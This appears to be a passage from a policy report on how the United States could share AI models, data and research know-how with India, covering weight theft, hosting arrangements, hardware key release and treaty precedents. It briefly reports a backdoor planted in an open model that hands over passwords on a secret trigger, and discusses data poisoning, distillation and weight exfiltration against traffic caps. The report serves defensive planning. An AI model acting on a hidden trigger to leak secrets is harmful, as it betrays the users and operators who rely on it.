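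Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports Microsoft and NVIDIA's warning that the original developer of an open model cannot control every copy or the changes people make to it. The same is true for the developer of a stolen model.

RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of the weights of a model that was among the most capable of its time: one from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Running a stolen model costs much less than training one. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent to produce about 750 words with a model of that kind. A thief still needs advanced chips, so export controls can limit how widely a thief uses a stolen model, but a small group would need only a few servers.

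Suppliers can at least make a leak traceable. Brown and colleagues found that a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights, took few resources to add and was fairly hard to remove. If an American company marked each copy differently, it could tell whether a leaked model came from the copy held in India. This might make the people guarding that copy more careful, but it would not get the model back.

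### Four ways to share a model

The United States could give India the use of a model in four main ways, which differ in what a breach would cost.

| Way of sharing | What a serious breach could cost | What the supplier could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from the US | Indian requests and answers; misuse through a stolen account | Close the account or change the safeguards |
| Weights in India, in a facility the US supplier runs and guards | The whole model, plus Indian data | Shut the facility, which does not affect copies already made |
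| Weights in India, on hardware that encrypts them in use | The whole model, if the attacker defeats the hardware | Refuse to release keys again |
| A full copy held by India | The whole model, possibly without the supplier knowing | Withhold new versions |

Keeping the models on servers in the United States and giving users in India remote access is safest for the supplier, because the supplier can watch for misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found and banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system its models run on.

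A customer can still collect a large number of a hosted model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Brown and colleagues note that the imitations typically perform much worse than the original. RAND recommends limiting how many requests one account can make, though an attacker can open many accounts. The risk exists in all four arrangements because a model must give answers to be useful. The supplier has the best chance of noticing distillation when it can see every request.

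The drawback for India is dependence, as it discovered in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the company received an order on June 12 barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and had to switch off both models for all customers, including Americans. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which had nothing to do with India. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular leading model. The Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions by July 1, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026). An Indian agency that relied on these models for defense against hackers would have been without them for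 more than two weeks.

If an American supplier puts the weights in its own facility in India, Indian data can stay in the country. Anthropic's plan to run Claude on Amazon's servers in India appears to work this way. The supplier chooses the staff and the software, but the building is under Indian jurisdiction and much of its workforce would probably be Indian. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the number had to fall to the low tens, and others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. A small group is easier to vet, and a foreign intelligence service or host government has fewer people to pressure.

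The third arrangement adds encryption. Ordinary encryption protects a file while stored or sent, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the processor and its memory, which even the person running the machine should not be able to read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was an important next step, but it was not yet ready for everyday use.

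Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes how one recent version, from the company OPAQUE, releases the keys. Suppose an Indian operator starts a model on a server in Mumbai. The server requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. Its processor then signs a reply containing the challenge and a fingerprint of the software it is running. The broker checks the signature, confirms that the hardware and software match what the supplier approved, and sends the decryption key in a form that only that server can open. If any check fails, the server gets no key and the weights stay encrypted.

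This would help against legal compulsion, because local staff cannot hand over a key they do not have. The same hardware could also hide an Indian bank's records from the American company. But the broker cannot tell a genuine processor from an attacker who has extracted its secret signing key, and researchers have already carried out physical attacks on such chips. Whoever controls the building has the most time and opportunity to attempt one. Thiergart and colleagues add that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, and that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for part of their protection. The OPAQUE standard is an early preview, and its public tests use simulated hardware evidence. Encrypted hardware could therefore stop a curious technician, and perhaps a criminal gang, but it is not yet a reliable defense against the host state.

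A full copy of the model would give India the most independence. Its armed forces could run the model on a network with no outside connection, and no American order could switch it off. The supplier could no longer see how India used the model and would have to trust Indian guards, Indian vetting and Indian reports of any loss. Staff also tend to make backups and test versions, and RAND lists poorly protected extra copies among the ways thieves get in.

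India would have its own reason to distrust a file of model weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a digital signature that shows whether a model matches the one its developer released. The signature would reveal changes made on the way to India, but not anything the supplier had hidden in the file from the start. According to Help Net Security, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to plant a backdoor in a model from Alibaba, which then handed over passwords when it encountered a secret trigger. Its researchers warned that almost none of the tools companies run today would detect the backdoor. India's old worry about hidden functions in foreign equipment therefore applies to weights too, and testing a model's behavior cannot fully rule them out.

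How much protection matters depends on the model. India can already download strong open models, and RAND points out that nobody gains by guarding a copy of a public file. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open model Kimi K3, says K3 still trails the best closed models but beats some of them on certain tasks. Losing a closed model that is no better than an open one would do the United States little harm. Losing a model like Mythos, which can find flaws in other people's software, would be much more serious.

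### Data is valuable in small pieces

A thief needs nearly all of a model's weights, but can sell or exploit a dataset one record at a time. A cap of one gigabyte a day on outgoing data might delay the theft of a model for months, but it would let out a million people's payment records in a day if each takes up one kilobyte. Protecting data therefore depends much more on deciding who can read which records, and on not collecting or sending those that the work does not need.

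India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which the government is phasing in, also imposes legal duties on the organization that decides why and how to use personal data, even when a contractor processes it. If an American AI company lost an Indian bank's customer records, the bank could face a fine. The bank has good reason to ask where the company processes the records and whether it keeps them for training.

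Military data also needs protection after a model has been trained on it. Suppose the two navies train a model to recognize submarines from both countries' sonar recordings. Each could secure its own recordings, but the weights would reflect both sets, and models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. If the partnership ended, neither navy could simply remove its contribution from the model. They would have to retrain the model without it, and each would have to trust the other to delete the old version. Before training, the two sides would need to agree on who may keep the model.

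Data from a partner can also harm the model. Someone who slipped altered recordings into the shared collection could teach the model to ignore a particular submarine. Thiergart and colleagues propose isolating all outside data until automated checks and human reviewers have cleared it, but they concede that the best current defenses are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Either country's data could pose this risk, and an honest partner might not know that someone had tampered with its collection.

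### Know-how leaks through people

Research know-how is the hardest to guard, although it may be worth as much as a finished model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, roughly a threefold gain each year, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need about nine times as much computing power as the leaders. Stealing the latest methods could remove most of that disadvantage, even if no weights were stolen.

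The study lists 44 ways know-how can leak. The experts it consulted rated human weaknesses as highly feasible routes for attackers of every level, including amateurs. An employee may say too much at a conference, or someone may read a screen over a colleague's shoulder. A cap on outgoing traffic does little to help, because a description of a new training method can fit in a short email.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing the knowledge, so that few people understand the whole method. They set out five security levels that build on the levels for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information and a program for detecting insider threats, which a normal company could manage. The top two involve isolated rooms, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Such measures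 might slow the research they protect, since researchers make progress partly by discussing each other's failures.

An American laboratory working with an Indian institute could apply this principle by sharing a finished model but not the methods used to train it. Indian engineers might adapt the model to local languages, for example, while the team that designed its training stayed in the United States. Sharing a full copy of the weights would weaken this protection, because the weights can reveal some of the training methods. Withholding the methods would also give India less reason to join, since learning to build such models is presumably a large part of what it wants from the partnership.

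American export rules can also cover know-how held by individuals. The June 2026 order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees inside the United States, because US law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export. Rules this broad may prevent some leaks, but they also give talented people a reason to take what they know to a laboratory elsewhere.

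## Could the agreements serve as a model for sharing AI?

Some parts of the agreements would work for AI, especially the single general text with specific annexes and the rule that neither side transfers anything until both agree. The parts that protect equipment after delivery would work less well, because a thief can copy a model without removing anything and nobody can switch the copy off. A closer precedent is the agreement the two countries signed in 2009 to protect American satellite parts launched on Indian rockets.

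No public proposal by an official or scholar to use the defense agreements as a template for AI has surfaced, so the comparison below is this report's own. The closest is the *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* (2026), which the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, wrote with ORF America after meetings with over 120 experts in Washington and Delhi. It recommends a council on AI standards, a framework for sharing datasets, a compact on who owns jointly developed AI, and trials of AI in military exercises such as Malabar. None of the recommendations in its executive summary builds on the defense agreements.

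### Which features carry over?

| Feature of the agreements | Model weights | Data | Research know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agreement plus specific annexes | Yes; an annex could name each model and building | Yes; BECAs usually work this way | Partly; an annex can name a project but not everything its members learn |
| Case-by-case consent | Yes, but only before the copy arrives | Yes, with the same limit | Weakly; people share ideas in conversation |
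| Supplier control of keys | Partly; it works while the weights stay encrypted | Partly; users must be able to read the records they work on | No |
| Custody and inspection | Custody yes, counting items no | Partly; records of who read what matter more | Hardly |
| Consent before onward sharing | Yes for the file, unclear for models made from it | Yes for the records, unclear for models trained on them | Hard to define or check |
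| Clearance of companies | Yes, if it covers data center operators | Yes | Yes; vetting people is the main protection |
| Fixed terms | Yes, if the supplier can confirm deletion | Partly; a trained model keeps traces | No; engineers cannot unlearn a method |
| Secret texts | Worth avoiding | Worth avoiding | Worth avoiding |

Annexes are the easiest feature to copy. Rosen and Jackson explain that CISMOAs leave many of their terms to annexes, which the two sides include or omit depending on their defense relationship. For AI, ministers could sign one text on vetting, reporting losses and onward transfer, and officials could add an annex for each model and site. A laboratory may replace a model within months, and neither government would want its ministers to renegotiate for every new version.

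Case-by-case consent gives a supplier of AI model weights less control than it gives a supplier of fuel. Once a laboratory hands over weights, it can no longer refuse individual uses of them, though it can withhold later versions. If the laboratory hosts the model instead, it can approve or refuse each request, much as a fuel supplier can.

The standard COMSEC rules combine guarded storage with regular counts of the stored items. Guarded rooms and trained custodians would help protect model weights too, but counting drives would not, because someone can copy a drive and leave it in its rack. Inspectors would need to check records of who entered the room, what software the servers ran and how much data left the building.

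The rule on onward sharing needs a new definition of what it covers. Suppose an Indian institute adapts an American model to Tamil and then wants to give its version to Sri Lanka. The adapted weights are a different file, but they contain nearly everything the American laboratory built. An agreement that only banned passing on "the model" would invite disputes over whether it covered the Tamil version. The sensible rule would cover any model derived from the shared weights, including one trained to imitate the shared model's answers, though imitations are much harder to detect.

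India has rules for giving companies security clearance, but they are mostly tied to defense licenses and would not cover the operator of an ordinary data center. Vetting people is almost the only feature of the agreements that carries over to sharing know-how.

### The limits of replacing a key

The biggest difference between COMSEC and AI is that the owner can shut out a stolen radio by switching to a new key, but can't disable a stolen, readable copy of a model's weights.

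This comparison is slightly unfair to the COMSEC model, because a new key does not protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. A stolen weights file is more like those recordings than the radio. The supplier can encrypt its remaining copies with a new key, but the old key would still open the stolen copy.

Controlling the keys would let the supplier recover from a theft in one case, when the thief takes an encrypted file but not its key. The supplier can then destroy the key, leaving the file unreadable. This works only if the key never left protected hardware and each copy has its own key, so that destroying one does not disable the others. Protected hardware is not yet a reliable defense against whoever controls the building it is in.

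A stolen model also loses value with time. If freely downloadable models match it two years later, the thief has had a two-year head start, which could still do great harm if the model can find flaws in other people's software. Encrypted messages can lose value too, since a ship's position matters only for hours. The difference remains, but because a stolen model's value declines, an agreement should probably concentrate on the period when a model is ahead of what anyone can download.

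Under BECA, the United States already shares data it cannot take back, such as gravity maps, and its main control is deciding whether to supply it. Sharing AI model weights would require the same decision in advance, plus custody controls like those on radios under COMCASA. None of India's agreements clearly combines both safeguards.

### The weights belong to companies

LEMOA, COMCASA and BECA commit defense ministries and the agencies under them. A company such as Anthropic would not be a party to such an agreement, so it would owe India nothing under it. If the Pentagon promised India uninterrupted access to a model, the company could still withdraw the model from sale.

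The foundational agreements also work because American law forbids certain transfers without them. Rosen and Jackson list three lawful ways to transfer defense articles: a sale between governments, a commercial export license, or an international agreement backed by a statute. India signed COMCASA because it could not get some equipment otherwise. But the Commerce Department never enforced its 2025 license requirement for closed model weights and has since withdrawn it, so an American company apparently needs no license to keep an ordinary commercial model in India. An AI agreement that demanded guards and inspections in exchange for permission to do something already legal would offer little to either the company or India.

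Washington would have more to offer on models it restricts individually, as it did with the order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. An agreement could set the conditions under which Indian agencies may use such models. This would be much narrower than regulating all AI trade between the two countries, and it would address India's complaint about Mythos, that there was no published test to meet. The Commerce Department would probably have to run the agreement, because a company that depends on the department's permission has a strong reason to obey its conditions.

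### A closer precedent: the 2009 launch agreement

The Technology Safeguards Agreement already deals with privately owned American technology on Indian soil. Hillary Clinton and S. M. Krishna signed it in New Delhi on July 20, 2009, during the same visit on which they announced the end-use monitoring arrangement. According to the trade publication SpaceNews, it lets India launch civil and other non-commercial satellites that contain American components.

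Washington worried about these launches because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit has much in common with a long-range missile. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this concern kept Brazil out of the main international group controlling missile technology for nearly a decade. Local engineers also have weeks to examine a satellite at a foreign launch site or learn from the visiting specialists.

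The text of India's agreement is public, unlike those of the three defense agreements. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Technology transfer cooperation* (2011) prints it in English and Hindi, with side letters, in 35 pages. According to IDSA, an Indian defense think tank, its central condition is that India must accept end-use checks and monitoring of spacecraft with American parts. The detailed procedures below come from a similar US agreement with Britain, printed in the UK Government's *Agreement in the form of an Exchange of Notes* (2020) before it had entered into force. The British agreement also covers American rockets, whereas the title of India's mentions only spacecraft, so India's clauses probably differ in places.

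Under the British text, a launch works roughly as follows:

1. The American company writes a plan for protecting its technology, in consultation with its British partner, and both governments approve the plan before anything arrives.
2. The two governments mark out "segregated areas" at the launch site, which only people authorized by the United States may enter.
3. In the wider "controlled areas", Britain decides who enters, along with the other governments involved, but people authorized by the United States can watch and inspect the American equipment without interruption.
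4. British participants may not take possession of the equipment unless the two governments agree otherwise.
5. Afterwards the equipment and technical data go back to the United States or to another approved place. If a launch fails, this includes any wreckage that searchers recover and identify.

The company's plan connects a private owner to an agreement between governments. DTSA's *Technology Transfer Control Plan (TTCP)*, a page from the Pentagon agency that reviews such plans, explains that each plan sets out how the company will meet its export license conditions. The agency's 2021 guidelines tightened the rules on foreign visitors and personal electronic devices. The US government can punish the company for breaking its license, and the host government has separately promised to keep its own people out.

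The results in India were quick but narrow. SatNews' *O.K. Given By U.S. For ISRO To Launch Algerian Sats* (2009) reported on August 13, just over three weeks after the signing, that Washington had cleared Algerian satellites with American parts for launch from India. But a State Department notice, *Licensing Satellite Components for Launch from India* (Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, 2009), kept a presumption of denial for commercial satellites. Applicants for the permitted launches had to name the buyer, manufacturer, orbit and rocket, and their licenses could be subject to American monitoring.

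The side letters promised talks on commercial launches, but SpaceNews reported in a later, undated article that the two sides had been negotiating for several years without a deal. American companies began flying small commercial satellites on Indian rockets in 2015, after Washington approved them individually. Starting with low-risk cases does not guarantee that an arrangement will expand, and a first AI agreement limited to one or two government agencies could fail to expand in the same way.

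The British text contains conditions India would find hard to accept in an AI agreement. Britain may not spend launch income on rocket or drone programs, although it may tax launches and spend that revenue freely. It must also get equivalent promises from other governments whose companies play a substantial part in launches using non-American rockets. The official summaries of India's agreement mention neither condition. An AI version might ask India to keep Russian or Chinese suppliers out of the building, which would be a reasonable security measure, but Indian critics would call it a loss of strategic autonomy.

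The analogy is weakest on time and use. A satellite stays at the launch site for weeks, while a model might stay for years. Nobody outside the segregated area needs to touch the satellite, but a model is useful only if people can send it questions and get answers back. The agreement is therefore a good pattern for controlling physical access, but a poor one for controlling what people send to the model and what it sends back.

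### For and against copying the agreements

The strongest argument for copying the agreements is that India accepted American controls it had refused for more than a decade, once the two sides tailored them. Paul points out that they customized even the names of LEMOA and COMCASA. If India, which is so protective of its autonomy, could accept American rules on encryption, it could presumably accept American rules on a model it wants as badly as Mythos.

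Critics could reply that nobody outside the two governments knows which controls India accepted. If India won an exception from the standard rules on American custodians, the example proves much less. But public evidence from before the foundational agreements also suggests that India can accept American inspectors at a confined site built for the purpose, even when it resists letting them onto its military bases. Besides the launch agreement, India accepted American visits in a 2010 arrangement on reprocessing, which recovers usable material from spent nuclear fuel. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, notes that India must admit American teams of up to ten people to each dedicated facility, at times the two sides agree on.

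A standing agreement could also save time. Rosen and Jackson argue that having the agreements "on the shelf" preserves flexibility, because commanders can't arrange everything during an emergency. CERT-In waited months for access to Mythos while its staff used weaker substitutes. But more than five years passed between COMCASA and the announcement of the drone sale, so a standing agreement does not guarantee a quick decision on a particular item.

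The most practical objection is that the agreements took so long to negotiate. GSOMIA took 15 years, LEMOA about 12 and COMCASA about 13. A restricted AI model could be obsolete long before such talks ended. Much of the delay came from a dispute about alliances that India has largely settled, but part came from the level at which the two sides negotiated. Rosen and Jackson report that a one-star officer normally negotiates a CISMOA for the United States and a three-star officer a BECA. With India, ministers negotiated in public, which made routine documents look momentous. Since AI would attract attention anyway, the best remedy is probably for ministers to sign a short agreement and leave the negotiations over models to officials.

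Another objection is that Indians cannot read the assurances their government obtained. After the sinking of the Dena, the government had no published clause to cite against rumors about American bases. But the paperwork from two visits in 2009 and 2010 shows that governments can choose whether to publish such texts. According to the Arms Control Association's *India, U.S. Agree on Defense Trade Monitoring*, an American official said in August 2009 that the monitoring text was final but not publicly available. The launch agreement signed on the same trip has been published. The two governments could also publish an AI agreement and keep only the site plans and security settings secret.

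The distrust since 2026 is a harder objection to answer. Indian politicians saw an American submarine sink a ship that had just left an Indian exercise, and Indian officials saw Washington cut off two leading models for everyone abroad with almost no notice. Cooperation continued on ship repairs, the drone lease and eventually access to Mythos, which suggests the distrust has not stopped the two governments from dealing with each other. But the distrust does make India less likely to rely on a promise of uninterrupted service.

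No clause could fully remove this worry. In the British launch agreement, the United States says it intends to approve the necessary licenses but keeps its full authority to refuse or change them. India would probably get a similar statement of intent, which a future president could override. A substitute on India's own servers, even a weaker one, would protect it better. American officials also have reasons for doubt, including India's Russian air defenses and the servers that went from Mumbai to Russia, so they would want safeguards that don't depend on trust.

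### A guarded server hall in India

In the hypothetical arrangement below, an American laboratory agrees to put the weights of a restricted model in a guarded building near Delhi. The model is very good at finding software flaws, and about 2,000 analysts at CERT-In and other agencies would use it to test government systems. The arrangement borrows from the precedents where they fit.

| Task | Who does it | Nearest precedent |
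|---|---|---|
| Signing | The foreign ministers sign a public agreement; the laboratory and CERT-In sign a contract under it | The 2009 launch agreement |
| Guarding | An Indian force guards the fence; people authorized by the United States control the server hall | Segregated areas in the British launch agreement |
| Logging | The laboratory records traffic and software; CERT-In keeps the text of requests and answers | None close |
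| Inspecting | Resident American staff and small visiting teams; Indian inspectors check the outgoing lines | Launch monitoring and the 2010 reprocessing arrangement |
| Shutting down | The laboratory, the US Commerce Department or the Indian government, each acting alone | The supplier's control of keys for secure radios |

The national security councils could settle the terms before the foreign ministers sign. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the councils, supported by the foreign ministries, ran the technology initiative the two countries launched in 2023. The defense ministries should not lead, since the model is civilian and the Pentagon does not own it. After the signing, the Commerce Department would place the model under a license requirement, if none applied, and issue the laboratory a license for this model alone. The laboratory would write a control plan, which the Commerce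 Department and India's IT ministry would both approve before any weights arrived.

India would vet its own citizens who work there, as it does under GSOMIA, and the laboratory would choose among those who pass. India would therefore have some influence over who enters the hall. Requiring an American and an Indian employee to enter together would reduce the risk, since either would have to persuade or deceive the other to misuse that access.

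Logging would probably be the hardest issue to settle. The laboratory wants to read requests to spot misuse, but CERT-In's requests would amount to a list of unrepaired flaws in Indian government systems. Before COMCASA, the Indian army asked whether Americans could read its messages, and CERT-In would have even more reason to ask. One compromise is to run the laboratory's misuse filter inside the building and send only flagged requests to two reviewers, one from each side. The laboratory would then see less than it does with an ordinary customer, and would miss any misuse the filter didn't flag.

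The small number of users makes theft over the network harder. If each analyst receives ten pages of answers a day, about 30 kilobytes, the whole group needs 60 megabytes a day, and hardware could cap outgoing traffic at that level. Suppose a thief shrinks a model with one trillion weights to a tenth of a bit per weight, which Brown and colleagues thought might be possible. The 12.5-gigabyte file would take 208 days to send. With a 1 percent chance of detection each day, the thief would have about a 12 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with 88 percent under a cap of one gigabyte a day.

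Analysts who ask for long stretches of code would need a looser limit on outgoing traffic, and at ten times the traffic the thief's chance of success rises to 81 percent. If the analysts worked inside the building instead, outgoing traffic would fall to almost nothing, but this would be very inconvenient for agencies in other cities.

Suppose a technician steals a storage drive containing a model's weights. If the weights are encrypted and nobody has extracted the key, the laboratory destroys the key and loses little. If the weights are readable, no one can get them back, and the agreement has to limit the damage. The laboratory should tell both governments within hours, so that companies in both countries can use the model to find and repair flaws in their systems before the thief exploits them. SCSP recommends a real-time exchange of information on AI-related threats, built on existing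 secure channels between the two countries' cyber commands, and that exchange would be a suitable way to send the warning.

GSOMIA would leave the investigation to India. That seems inadequate here, because the suspects could include Indian officials, or American employees whom India has no power to question once they go home. A joint investigation with access to both sets of logs would be better, and both governments would have to agree to it before the weights arrived.

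If another American attack embarrassed Delhi and parliament demanded that the building close, India could cut the power or refuse visas to the American staff. Washington could order the laboratory to stop releasing keys, and the servers would stop working when their current authorization ran out, perhaps after a week. The agreement should promise longer notice before a cutoff over a political dispute than over a suspected theft, though Washington could break that promise.

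The main danger is a forced entry while the model is running, because the processors then hold the weights in readable form. The control plan should therefore make the servers shut down and erase their keys if anyone opens the hall without authorization. India would need to approve this in advance, because an unexplained shutdown during a crisis would look like sabotage. Staff from both sides would then watch the drives being destroyed, and India would keep its requests and the model's answers.

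A ten-year term would make little sense for sharing an AI model that might be obsolete in two. Three years would be long enough to repay the cost of the building, and counting them from a date printed in the agreement would avoid the doubt about when LEMOA ends. Six months before the term ended, officials would decide whether to renew the agreement, install a newer model or close the building. If downloadable models had caught up by then, the laboratory could offer the old model through an ordinary data center without the guards.

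Deciding what to do with any version of the model that the laboratory had retrained on Indian data would be harder, because neither side could remove its contribution. SCSP wants a compact on who owns jointly developed AI, which would help with royalties but would not settle which files a server operator must delete. The simplest rule is to destroy the retrained version unless both governments agree to keep it. India would then lose the benefit of that training, so CERT-In might prefer to supply its records with each request instead of letting the laboratory train on them.
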